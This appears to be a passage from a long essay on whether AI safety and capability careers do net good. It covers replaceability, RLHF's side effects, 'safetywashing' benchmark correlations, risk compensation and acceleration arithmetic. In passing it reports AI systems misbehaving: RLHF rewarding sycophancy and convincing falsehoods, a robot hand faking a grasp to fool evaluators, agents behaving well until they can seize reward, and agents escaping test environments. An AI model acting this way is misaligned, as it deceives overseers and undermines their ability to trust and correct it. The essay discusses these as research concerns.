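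The organisation kept the part of the argument about donations. Few people give away 30% of their income, so whoever would have taken a donor's job instead would almost certainly have spent the money on something else. But Todd now thought this was a fairly weak argument for earning to give and preferred others, such as the freedom to move donations between causes.

Five years later, in the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd described to his colleague Arden Koehler how one might work out a real case. He divides a person's true impact by the impact they appear to have, so a doctor who seems to save 100 lives but saves only ten more than would have been saved anyway has a factor of 10%. The factor depends on diminishing returns, on supply and demand, on how far pay fails to reflect what the best people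 achieve, and on what the people displaced do next. He guessed that supply and demand alone would cut a person's impact by about half on average. Because that is small compared with the uncertainty about which organisations do any good, he told people to worry more about fit and about the employer.

Todd also argued that a person who wants to do good can hardly be useless. Either nobody else could do her job, and she adds all of its value, or somebody else could, and that person is free to do other good work. Koehler answered that this fails when there are too few good jobs. If the field has 100 useful posts and 101 suitable people, taking the last post only changes which person goes without one.

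### Applying it to jobs in AI

A graduate who excuses capability work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway has to apply the same reasoning to safety work. In the earlier worked example, one additional safety researcher saved 115,000 lives in expectation. If taking a safety post adds only half a researcher to the field, the figure drops to 57,500. If a fixed budget pays for a fixed number of posts, her impact is only the difference between what she achieves and what the person hired in her place would have achieved.

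Discounting only the harm or only the good because someone else would take the job can change whether the job seems harmful or beneficial. Suppose eight-tenths of a job advances capabilities and two-tenths makes systems safer, and that each tenth does one unit of harm or good. The job does six units of net harm. If a replacement would divide their time in the same way, replaceability reduces the net harm a graduate does by taking the job, but doesn't turn it into a net good. If the graduate counts only a tenth of the harm but all of the good, the job appears to do 1.2 units of net good.

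She could justify the different treatment if her replacement would do the capability work but not the safety work. Like the donor's argument, this depends on her doing something the next person would not have done. The argument is much harder to make for someone applying to a safety team. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* starts from the observation that the next-best candidate for a job often has similar values and skills, which must be common where most applicants fear the same catastrophe. So the work a safety-minded person does on her own initiative may be less replaceable than the work in her job description.

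The harm done in a job also depends on how good the person hired is. An employer picks the applicant it expects to do the job best, so if the job is to make models more capable, the person who takes it probably makes them more capable than the runner-up would have. Todd thought a top candidate could plausibly do twice as much as a marginal one. On a capability team, such a candidate would be responsible for at least half of the progress she appears to make, even if the company would certainly have filled the job without her.

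Frontier AI companies pay very well, which is some evidence that they would struggle to fill the job with someone else. A company has little reason to pay a researcher far more than an equally good runner-up would accept. But pay can also be high because places are limited. British barristers earn a lot partly because their profession limits its numbers, so a new barrister takes a place that someone else would have filled. To tell whether talent is scarce or places are limited, we need to know whether good applicants are being turned away. If a company hires everyone who meets its standard, each recruit adds almost a whole researcher. If it has only enough chips for 50 people's experiments, the fifty-first adds much less, whatever the salary.

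A recruit who is easily replaced at one company may still add to the industry. If she takes a job at one AI developer, the runner-up may do the same work at a rival. Her hiring then barely changes the first company's output but adds a researcher to the field, unless the rival would otherwise have hired someone from outside AI. If a danger depends on the whole industry's progress, one company's list of applicants is a poor guide to how replaceable she is.

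### Are safety posts easier to fill?

In 2020 Todd said that AI safety groups had money to spare and that anyone good enough at the research could usually get a job. If so, a newcomer who was good enough would have added nearly one full worker to the field. He said that more money could not quickly produce such people, because the research goes better when the researcher cares deeply about the problem.

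That description is now out of date for beginners because applicants have surged and managers are scarce. If a lack of supervisors limits the number of junior posts, a new researcher who gets one mostly displaces another new researcher. An experienced manager who can supervise six people whom nobody else had time for might add seven workers, including herself. The labour-market formula doesn't account for this because it treats everyone in a market as doing the same job.

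Capability jobs probably differ from safety jobs in two ways that have opposite effects on how much a recruit adds. Fast-growing companies with large budgets are closer to hiring everyone who meets their standard, so a recruit adds more. But engineers can move between AI and other software work more easily than safety researchers can find another employer that shares their aim, so more engineers may leave or stay away when the field fills up, and a recruit then adds less. If the effect of growth is larger, as seems likely while companies are still short of people, a junior capability researcher adds more to her field than a junior safety researcher adds to hers. That would weaken the case for taking capability work as a fallback on the grounds that one is replaceable there.

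The value of taking a safety job also depends on what the unsuccessful applicants do next. A machine learning graduate who narrowly misses a safety post may take a job building models instead. If so, the person hired has added little to safety and has also added a capable engineer to model development. If she finds a different safety project, the person hired has added almost one full worker to safety.

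The runner-up may be an AI agent rather than a person, since agents can already do some alignment research cheaply. If a company would otherwise give the work to agents, hiring someone adds nearly one human job but hardly any research. In its 2014 article, 80,000 Hours modelled the number of jobs but cautioned that an industry's output is what matters in the end.

Hiring records could answer much of this. For both kinds of post, they could show how often employers left a job empty after their first choice declined, how long it took to fill, and how the eventual recruit performed compared with people hired as first choices. Following the rejected finalists for two or three years would show how many went into safety work, capability work or neither. Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts offers some limited data. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed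 to its mission, but it gave about 12 a trial of several months and hired five. Todd took this as a sign that people ready to do the job were still scarce, since the funder could have afforded to hire more. But he admitted that he did not know its reasons, and training new staff also takes up a lot of senior people's time.

To estimate the elasticities, economists would need a sudden change in supply unrelated to demand, such as a new visa rule that let many more machine learning researchers into one country. Newcomers would mostly be displacing others if pay fell and employment hardly moved, and mostly adding to the total if employment rose by nearly the number of arrivals. To compare the two fields, economists would need the same rule to affect safety researchers too, and there may be too few of them to measure.

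A graduate with an offer cannot wait for any of this. 80,000 Hours suggests that she ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. Employers have a reason to tell their first choice that she would be hard to replace, so she may learn more by asking what happened the last time someone turned them down.

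## Does safety research also make AI more capable?

A system that reliably does what people want is safer in one respect, but it is also more useful, so it sells better and brings in money that companies can spend on stronger models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in capability that safety work causes as a side effect. Such gains would count as harm in the earlier estimates of lives saved.

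People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the simulated backflip. Alignment researchers developed it, and it then helped turn language models into products.

### How RLHF works, and why alignment researchers wanted it

Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text. When given a question, the model may continue with more questions instead of answering. People therefore write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.

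People then compare the model's answers to the same request, as they compared clips of the backflip, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score them. In the usual formula, only the gap between the scores matters:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of two points it is 88%. Finally, developers train the language model by trial and error to write answers with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for changing the model too much from its starting version. Without the penalty, the model may learn to write strange text that the reward model overrates, much as the robot learned strange movements.

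Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that the simplest plausible way to align a system is for people to judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system could behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He was interested in possible repairs, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would study its failures.

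*Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists some of those failures, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and an incentive to deceive. RLHF rewards whatever gets a person's approval, including a convincing falsehood. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

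Christiano's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and some of its members later applied the method to OpenAI's products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

Christiano defended the work soon afterwards. He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capability should also be small. He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

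A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment. Christiano found that figure unreasonable until the critic explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion a year. An increase of 2 to 5% seemed plausible to both. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

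The loss of a few weeks can be measured by the safety work people would have done in that time. With about 1,100 people in the field, four weeks come to about 85 years of work, or roughly two careers, and 16 weeks come to about 340 years. If lost time were the only harm, RLHF would have been worthwhile on Christiano's figures if it helped alignment as much as two extra researchers would have over their whole careers. That seems a modest requirement for a method on which so much later alignment work depends. But the critic worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn new companies into the race and made regulation harder, which this comparison doesn't include.

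The two men also disagreed about how much RLHF improved the product, and the evidence was poor. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as their initial training text. A company may also care less about average quality than about how often its chatbot embarrasses it. The critic pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which outsiders believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he considered it unsellable. Another participant answered that Microsoft might have just trained it poorly.

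Someone else in the discussion told Christiano that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that he was responsible for the harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently also makes a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good. He is right that the argument leaves out the benefits. If other people would have developed RLHF two years later, his work gave companies a better product two years early, and also gave alignment researchers two more years to study what goes wrong with it.

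His best argument is that these two effects were unequal, because his team did the work before it had much commercial value. But he conceded that the early start had also helped alignment less than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

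Christiano wrote that researchers working on RLHF should have to argue that their work addresses an important failure, and he did not claim that all such work is alignment research. He thought safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train language models in the first place than by working on RLHF.

### Measuring the side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers measure capability externalities. Researchers would first measure how much a method advances a safety goal, then check whether it also improves general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores on Atari games. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety research to improve safety relative to capability, and advised more cautious researchers to look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

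Hendrycks and Mazeika used the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything a system saw in training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so someone can raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. Other methods improve detection without improving accuracy, which is what Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted from safety research. They were doubtful about training models on users' preferences across many tasks, as RLHF does. Users prefer smarter answers, so the training can make the model more capable in general.

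The test is useful for comparing methods, but it can miss the effect that Christiano and his critic were arguing about. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers may make the chatbot much easier to sell without changing its exam scores.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined the tests themselves. Hendrycks was one of the team, so this is not an independent check on his earlier proposal. The researchers took 26 chat models' results on a dozen capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score.

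Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation between pairs of capability tests averaged about 0.68, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
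|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

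Scores on about half of the tests largely tracked capability, so a company could train a bigger model, score higher on one of them and announce a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". They thought researchers also did it to win grants, and that people tended to count anything a safety team published as safety research.

A small change in how a safety test is scored can greatly affect how closely its results track capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives answers with 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in language models, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even if calibration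 does not.

These correlations show that more capable models do better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes AI more capable. That raises a different problem for the graduate. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, research on that fault makes little difference. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to choose problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. By that standard, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge looked like better choices in 2024 than truthfulness as TruthfulQA measured it.

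Later studies suggest that the correlations are a less dependable guide than they seemed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests said to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Whether "bias" correlates with capability may therefore depend on which bias test is used. They also found that the accuracy score from the BBQ bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model.

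Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. In one of their tests, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The test's main score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

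Their results also show that small samples can mislead. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Two of the safety tests seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but this disappeared when they had 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations may be unstable too, although the very high ones are harder to attribute to chance.

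Researchers have not settled whether more capable agents are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that capability and safety only partly improve together, and that safety training made agents less vulnerable than capability gains alone would predict. Some of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

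All these studies compare finished models. To measure how much a safety method adds to capability, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the method, and then follow what the company did with the result.

### Interpretability, robustness and evaluations

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They might catch a model that gives acceptable answers while pursuing some other aim, which no test of its answers would reveal. The same tools could help engineers find and fix the cause of a model's failures at arithmetic. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out because it had no well-established tests, so how much it advances capabilities is largely a matter of opinion. The effect probably depends on the project. A tool for detecting lies helps engineers build stronger models less than a general account of how models learn does.

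Robustness research aims to keep systems working when inputs are unusual or hostile. In Ren and colleagues' data, whether robustness rose with capability depended on the type of input. Resistance to older attacks, such as misspelt or reworded questions, mostly rose with capability, and performance on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary image recognition. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, so work on jailbreaks is less likely to address a problem that scale would have solved anyway. This research can still increase sales, because a customer such as a bank may refuse to buy an agent that strangers can hijack.

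Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. They can show a company or government that a model is dangerous before its release, but developers can also use them as targets. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers learn to supervise systems that know more than they do. Wang and colleagues used it to measure capability. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety tests said they often did not know whether anyone used them, or for what.

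Researchers can also have to build a dangerous system to demonstrate a danger. Christiano wanted them to build small examples of agents that behave well until they can seize their reward. One reader objected that making such agents more like a future threat would require learning more about how to create that threat's abilities. Of these kinds of work, testing existing models for known faults seems the least likely to advance capability, and building new agents to demonstrate new faults seems the most likely.

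### When a safer model gets released sooner

A safety method can work as intended and still increase the danger if people respond by taking more risks, a tendency economists call "risk compensation". For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Similarly, an AI company with a better safety method may release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if the company releases it, and the company will release only models it believes have a risk of 1% or less. A method that halves the risk leads the company to release the model, so the world faces a 1% risk instead of none. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same method cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. Let q be the chance that the company would have released the model without the method. The risk is 2% × q without the method and 1% with it, so the method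 helps only if q is above 50%. More generally, a method that removes a fraction f of the risk from a released model helps only if q is greater than 1 − f.

A method that removes nine-tenths of the danger therefore helps unless the company was at least 90% likely to hold the model back without it. Weak methods that look strong are more worrying. If the company believes a method halves the danger but it really removes only a tenth, the method helps only if the company was more than 90% likely to release the model anyway. This calculation ignores the product's benefits and the possibility that a less careful rival releases something worse in the meantime.

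By this reasoning, the case for safety research looks stronger when a company is careless, because the company would have released the model anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a similar answer in 2022, noting that many companies had no safety research team. But they warned the field to guard against a false sense of security later.

Critics of RLHF also complained that it hides a model's faults and so removes the pressure to fix them properly. Christiano replied that companies without RLHF would have hidden the same faults with cruder tricks. That is probably true of faults that customers notice, but his reply is less reassuring if a model has learned to please the people who check it.

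### Should safety researchers publish?

Anyone can read a published safety paper, including people who want to build more capable models. Keeping the paper secret has a drawback too, because a safety method protects people only from models built by companies that know about it. Christiano thought it was unrealistic to count on nobody else thinking of RLHF, and he expected people to avoid its dangers by understanding them.

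The case for publishing is therefore strongest when every developer needs the result and would gain little else from it, as with a better defence against jailbreaks. It is weakest when a finding would help many people train models faster but help only a few make them safer. Researchers could share such a finding privately with the teams that need it, or wait until others have found it. But secrecy makes claims harder to check, as when Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed. Secrecy also does little to stop colleagues inside a company from using the finding.

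Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with capability. They doubted that asking people to use a test responsibly would work, because later researchers had often ignored such requests. They preferred tests on which a model cannot improve just by becoming more capable.

### Is technical safety research harmful on balance?

Some critics go much further, arguing that technical safety research at the leading AI companies does more harm than good. One of them thinks nobody can make a system safe for every use and every user, because it can fail in too many ways. On this view, the research achieves almost nothing, but it helps companies sell their models and leads the public, politicians and idealistic recruits to believe the danger is under control, so people who might have demanded limits on AI don't. He would prefer companies to restrict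 each system to a narrow, well-understood use, as makers of medical devices and aircraft do.

In the discussion that followed, one respondent said that if the research were merely hopeless, its value would be close to zero rather than negative. To show that it is harmful, the critic has to show that it reassures people more than it protects them, or that it adds a great deal to capability. The respondent was also uneasy with the implication that companies would do better to spend less on safety. The critic accepted much of that implication and said he would rather companies admitted they were racing ahead recklessly than employed safety staff for show.

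They also disagreed about whether safety research has to work forever. The respondent doubted that present methods would control arbitrarily powerful systems, but thought they might work long enough for people to get important safety work from AI systems. The critic answered that people who say this have not studied the basic limits of control. The agents that reduced ten known alignment faults are some evidence that safety research can make some progress, at least on faults that people can already measure.

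The respondent's best point was about the effect of one more researcher, not of the whole field. Outsiders can see that a company has a safety team, but few can tell whether the team is any good. If so, a talented researcher who joins an existing team may make the models safer without reassuring the public more, and staying away would not make the public less reassured. The critic called this a fair argument and said he would think about it. It applies less well to a famous researcher or a company's first safety hire, because outsiders would notice either.

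## Can research that advances AI be justified by the safety it brings?

Safety researchers can make AI more capable by accident. Other people do it deliberately and justify it by the ways they expect it to improve safety, for example by giving them stronger models to study, a say in how a company behaves, or skills for a later career in safety. For *Anonymous advice*, which Benjamin Hilton compiled in 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take work that also advances AI. Eleven replied, and none wanted to be named.

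By a rough count, four of the eleven would steer people away from capability research by default, four were mostly open to it, and three thought it depended on the project or the precautions taken. 80,000 Hours chose them for their range of views, so the even split doesn't show what the whole field believed. The eleven also wrote around the time of GPT-4, before AI agents could do much research or break out of a test environment.

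The experts, whom 80,000 Hours numbered, disagreed less about acceleration than their split over capability jobs suggests. Expert 1 and Expert 10 were both fairly open to such jobs, but Expert 1 wished AI companies would slow down, and Expert 10 thought faster progress was bad, other things being equal. They thought one person sped up progress so little that the benefits of the job could easily outweigh the harm. Expert 9 disagreed that one person's effect was so small, because a few very talented people account for a large part of the field's progress.

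Several of them also objected to the single label. Expert 6 was most worried about research that removes an obstacle to AGI, such as a cheaper way to train large models that understand the world. Expert 6 thought people should avoid that work unless it has a clear alignment benefit or they take care over how it is used, and that career benefits are not enough to justify it. But Expert 6 thought students should choose the project that teaches them most, because hardly any student project matters much. Expert 5 cared most about secrecy and thought it unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or make AI companies look like a good investment.

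### Does safety research need stronger models?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives one of the fullest arguments for building powerful models in order to make them safe. The company expected some of the worst safety problems to appear only in systems close to human ability. It also thought that some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI (which trains a model to follow a written set of principles), worked only on large models. It argued that researchers needed to see how safety problems and their solutions changed as models grew, and that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers could prove it only by using them.

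Some of this has held up. Debate did need far larger models than Christiano had hoped, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together in a way nobody could have studied in the chatbots of 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared alignment research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

There are reasons to study strong models, but people can do so without building stronger ones. Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, although they usually can't retrain it or look inside. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the world needed an organisation that could work with large models, put safety first, and quickly get new safety methods into real products. However, a company or a government could give outside researchers much of the access they lack without anyone founding another competitor.

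The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because people could not have used the extra time well. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, safety researchers have plenty to do before they need the next model. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. Expert 9 already criticized the argument in 2023, calling people who sped up AI for the sake of better safety experiments "extremely irresponsible".

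### Problems that take years in sequence

Expert 3 accepted that some alignment work will be much easier once researchers have an AGI to study, but thought capability research uses up time that other work needs. Some problems must be solved in steps that each depend on the one before, so hiring more people doesn't speed up the work much. In Expert 3's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has five years after inventing AGI before someone destroys the world with it.

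Five years with an AGI are enough for half of the problem. Researchers therefore have to solve the other half beforehand, which takes them ten years at the slower rate. For any dates, the share they solve in time is:

years before AGI ÷ 20 + years after AGI ÷ 10

Suppose AGI is 12 years away and they start now. They solve 60% of the problem before it arrives and the rest in the four years after, with a year to spare. If capability research brings AGI forward to eight years from now, they solve 40% before it arrives and 50% in the five years after, and run out of time with 10% left.

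The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10. If an AGI could help people finish the whole problem in five years or less, they would not need a head start, and some researchers hope to hand most alignment work to AI systems. Chen and colleagues' agents worked through known faults in days, but only where people had already built the tests. Expert 3 also admitted that few people can tell which problems have to be solved in sequence, and so recommended a simple rule that researchers should not advance capabilities, and should do it in private if they must.

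### Would slower progress now mean a jump later?

In the same example, a year before AGI contributes 5% of the solution and a year after it contributes 10%. Faster progress would therefore help if bringing AGI forward by a year lengthened the safe period after it by more than six months. People who worry about an overhang think something like this can happen.

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that could make later AI progress sudden. Suppose companies stopped training larger models for five years while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful. The first company to resume could then skip several generations, and safety researchers would have hardly any time with the models in between. Expert 6 made the same argument about spending. If companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase their spending quickly when AGI is near. Progress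 would then be slower at the most dangerous stage, and people would have longer to study models just short of AGI and to adapt laws and institutions to them.

Spending on training still had room to grow in 2023, when Anthropic noted that training a leading model cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. But Expert 6 pointed out that companies that spend more on training usually remove other obstacles to AGI too, and that plenty of alignment research doesn't need the strongest models. A pause might also shrink the stock of chips, because companies that aren't training larger models would order fewer.

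The argument gives the least support to the research a machine learning graduate is likely to do. Finding a more efficient way to train models uses up no spare chips or money, and it lets companies do more with whatever is left. Recursive self-improvement is another difficulty for the argument, because if AI systems can speed up their own development, progress near AGI could be sudden even if companies had no unused money or chips left.

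### Speeding up safety relative to danger

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. People who follow this policy ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances danger, and they don't need to decide whether faster technological progress is good in general. A researcher who advances training efficiency by a day and safety by a week has helped, if both estimates are right.

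Expert 9 noted that a talented person who chooses safety over capability research helps in two ways, by speeding up safety work and by not speeding up capability research. Anthropic adopted the idea too, and wrote in 2023 that a key aim was to "differentially accelerate" safety work. It left most of its capability research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field.

Expert 8 thought that companies and funders should follow the policy but that individuals often can't, because so much safety work also advances capabilities. Some fields that once looked like capability research have become part of safety research, and Expert 8 expected more to follow, so it would be useful to have people who want to reduce AI risk spread across machine learning. This is a good reason for them to work in neighbouring fields such as security or human-computer interaction, but a much weaker reason to work on training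 efficiency, which fairly clearly speeds up AI.

### What does a delay cost?

Slowing AI progress can also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people who want faster progress expect AI to cure many more diseases. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, considered the largest version of this loss. If people could one day settle much of the accessible universe, every year of delay loses a huge number of good lives. Bostrom still concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed, because extinction would lose all of that future and a delay only a small part. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

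No one alive now would benefit from waiting that long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the cases he modelled, he advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

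Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that didn't kill them would extend that to 1,400. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them was below about 97%. Bostrom has warned against treating such a figure as an acceptable level of risk, because the calculation leaves out a great deal. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added that he had not analysed which timing would minimise existential risk, and that an overall verdict would depend on other factors too.

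Even if launching a superintelligence is better than never launching one, launching it a year later may be better still. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of humanity. Even if a superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a year of safety work that cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive, in expectation, than would die during the wait. Once another year of work would reduce the risk by less than that, there is a case for launching sooner.

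Dangers other than AI raise the threshold a little. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the extra time a delay gives people to make a launch safer with their longer exposure to threats that a superintelligence might remove. If those threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.85 percentage points to be worthwhile.

*Full speed ahead*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, discusses both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Whatever the numbers, the comparison with surgery has a problem with consent. A patient can agree to an operation, but an AI company would be deciding for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, and nobody has asked most of them.

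### How many hours can one person afford to add?

All these arguments depend on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that delaying dangerous AI by a year would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. A year has 8,766 hours, so each hour of acceleration would add about 0.23 in 100,000 to the risk. In the earlier worked example, one more safety researcher in a field of 1,000 cut the risk by 1.4 in 100,000, which about six hours of acceleration would cancel.

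Now suppose the graduate spends five years as one of 10,000 researchers who push AI forward. Progress also needs chips and money, so let the elasticity of progress to labour be 0.3, which means that 1% more researchers make it 0.3% faster. She then brings dangerous AI forward by:

(0.3 ÷ 10,000) × 5 years × 8,766 hours ≈ 1.3 hours

Those 1.3 hours add 3 in a million to the risk, about a fifth of what the safety researcher removes. If her years of capability research lead to an ordinary safety career, or bring as much safety in some other way, she has done more good than harm. She breaks even if the chance of that is about 21%. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

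| Assumption | Hours of acceleration | Risk added, per million | Risk removed, per million | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.3 | 3 | 14 | Less risk |
| A year's delay makes no difference | 1.3 | 0 | 14 | Less risk |
| Elasticity of 1 | 4.4 | 10 | 14 | Less risk |
| Elasticity of 1, 6,000 researchers | 7.3 | 17 | 14 | More risk |
| 1,000 researchers | 13 | 30 | 14 | More risk |
| A year's delay cuts the risk by 10 points | 1.3 | 15 | 14 | More risk |
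| 10% chance of a safety career | 1.3 | 3 | 1.4 | More risk |

The 6,000 comes from Expert 8, who argued that one more person adds little to the field because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One part in 6,000 and one safety researcher's effect on the risk both sound negligible. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, adding 1/6,000 to the field for five years does slightly more harm than a safety career does good. Expert 8 also doubted that faster AI progress would reduce safety much, and the conclusion depends more on that belief than on the 1/6,000.

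There is little agreement about the elasticity. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If computing power is the main limit on progress, one more researcher adds little. METR's estimate that AI use caused most of Anthropic's speed-up suggests instead that research labour, human or automated, matters a lot.

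The balance also depends on ability. A researcher ten times as productive as her average colleague brings AI forward by about 13 hours, more than the six hours that a safety career offsets. If she is also ten times as good at safety research, the balance doesn't change, provided she actually does that research. Expert 11 considered somebody whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months. On the numbers above, that would add a percentage point to the risk, as much as doubling the safety field from 1,000 people to 2,000 would remove. Expert 11 advised keeping such an insight from one's employer.

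Nobody has measured the two percentage points either, but Amodei's claim about an extra year or two implies a similar figure. If two more years halved a 10% risk, each year would lower it by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

The calculation looks much worse for a company than for a junior employee, and Expert 8 said the argument about small contributions didn't apply to companies or large funders. On the same numbers, a company that brings the frontier forward by one month adds 0.17 points of risk, and the field would need about 120 more safety researchers to offset that. A company that wants to justify its work on safety grounds probably has to change what its rivals do.

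### How could a careful developer help?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can spread safer practices to its rivals, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its responsible practices attract good recruits. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

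Expert 3 thought a careful team was not enough, because the most overoptimistic team decides what happens to everybody. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company does this is 41%. Adding a more careful sixth company, with a 5% chance, still raises the total to 44%.

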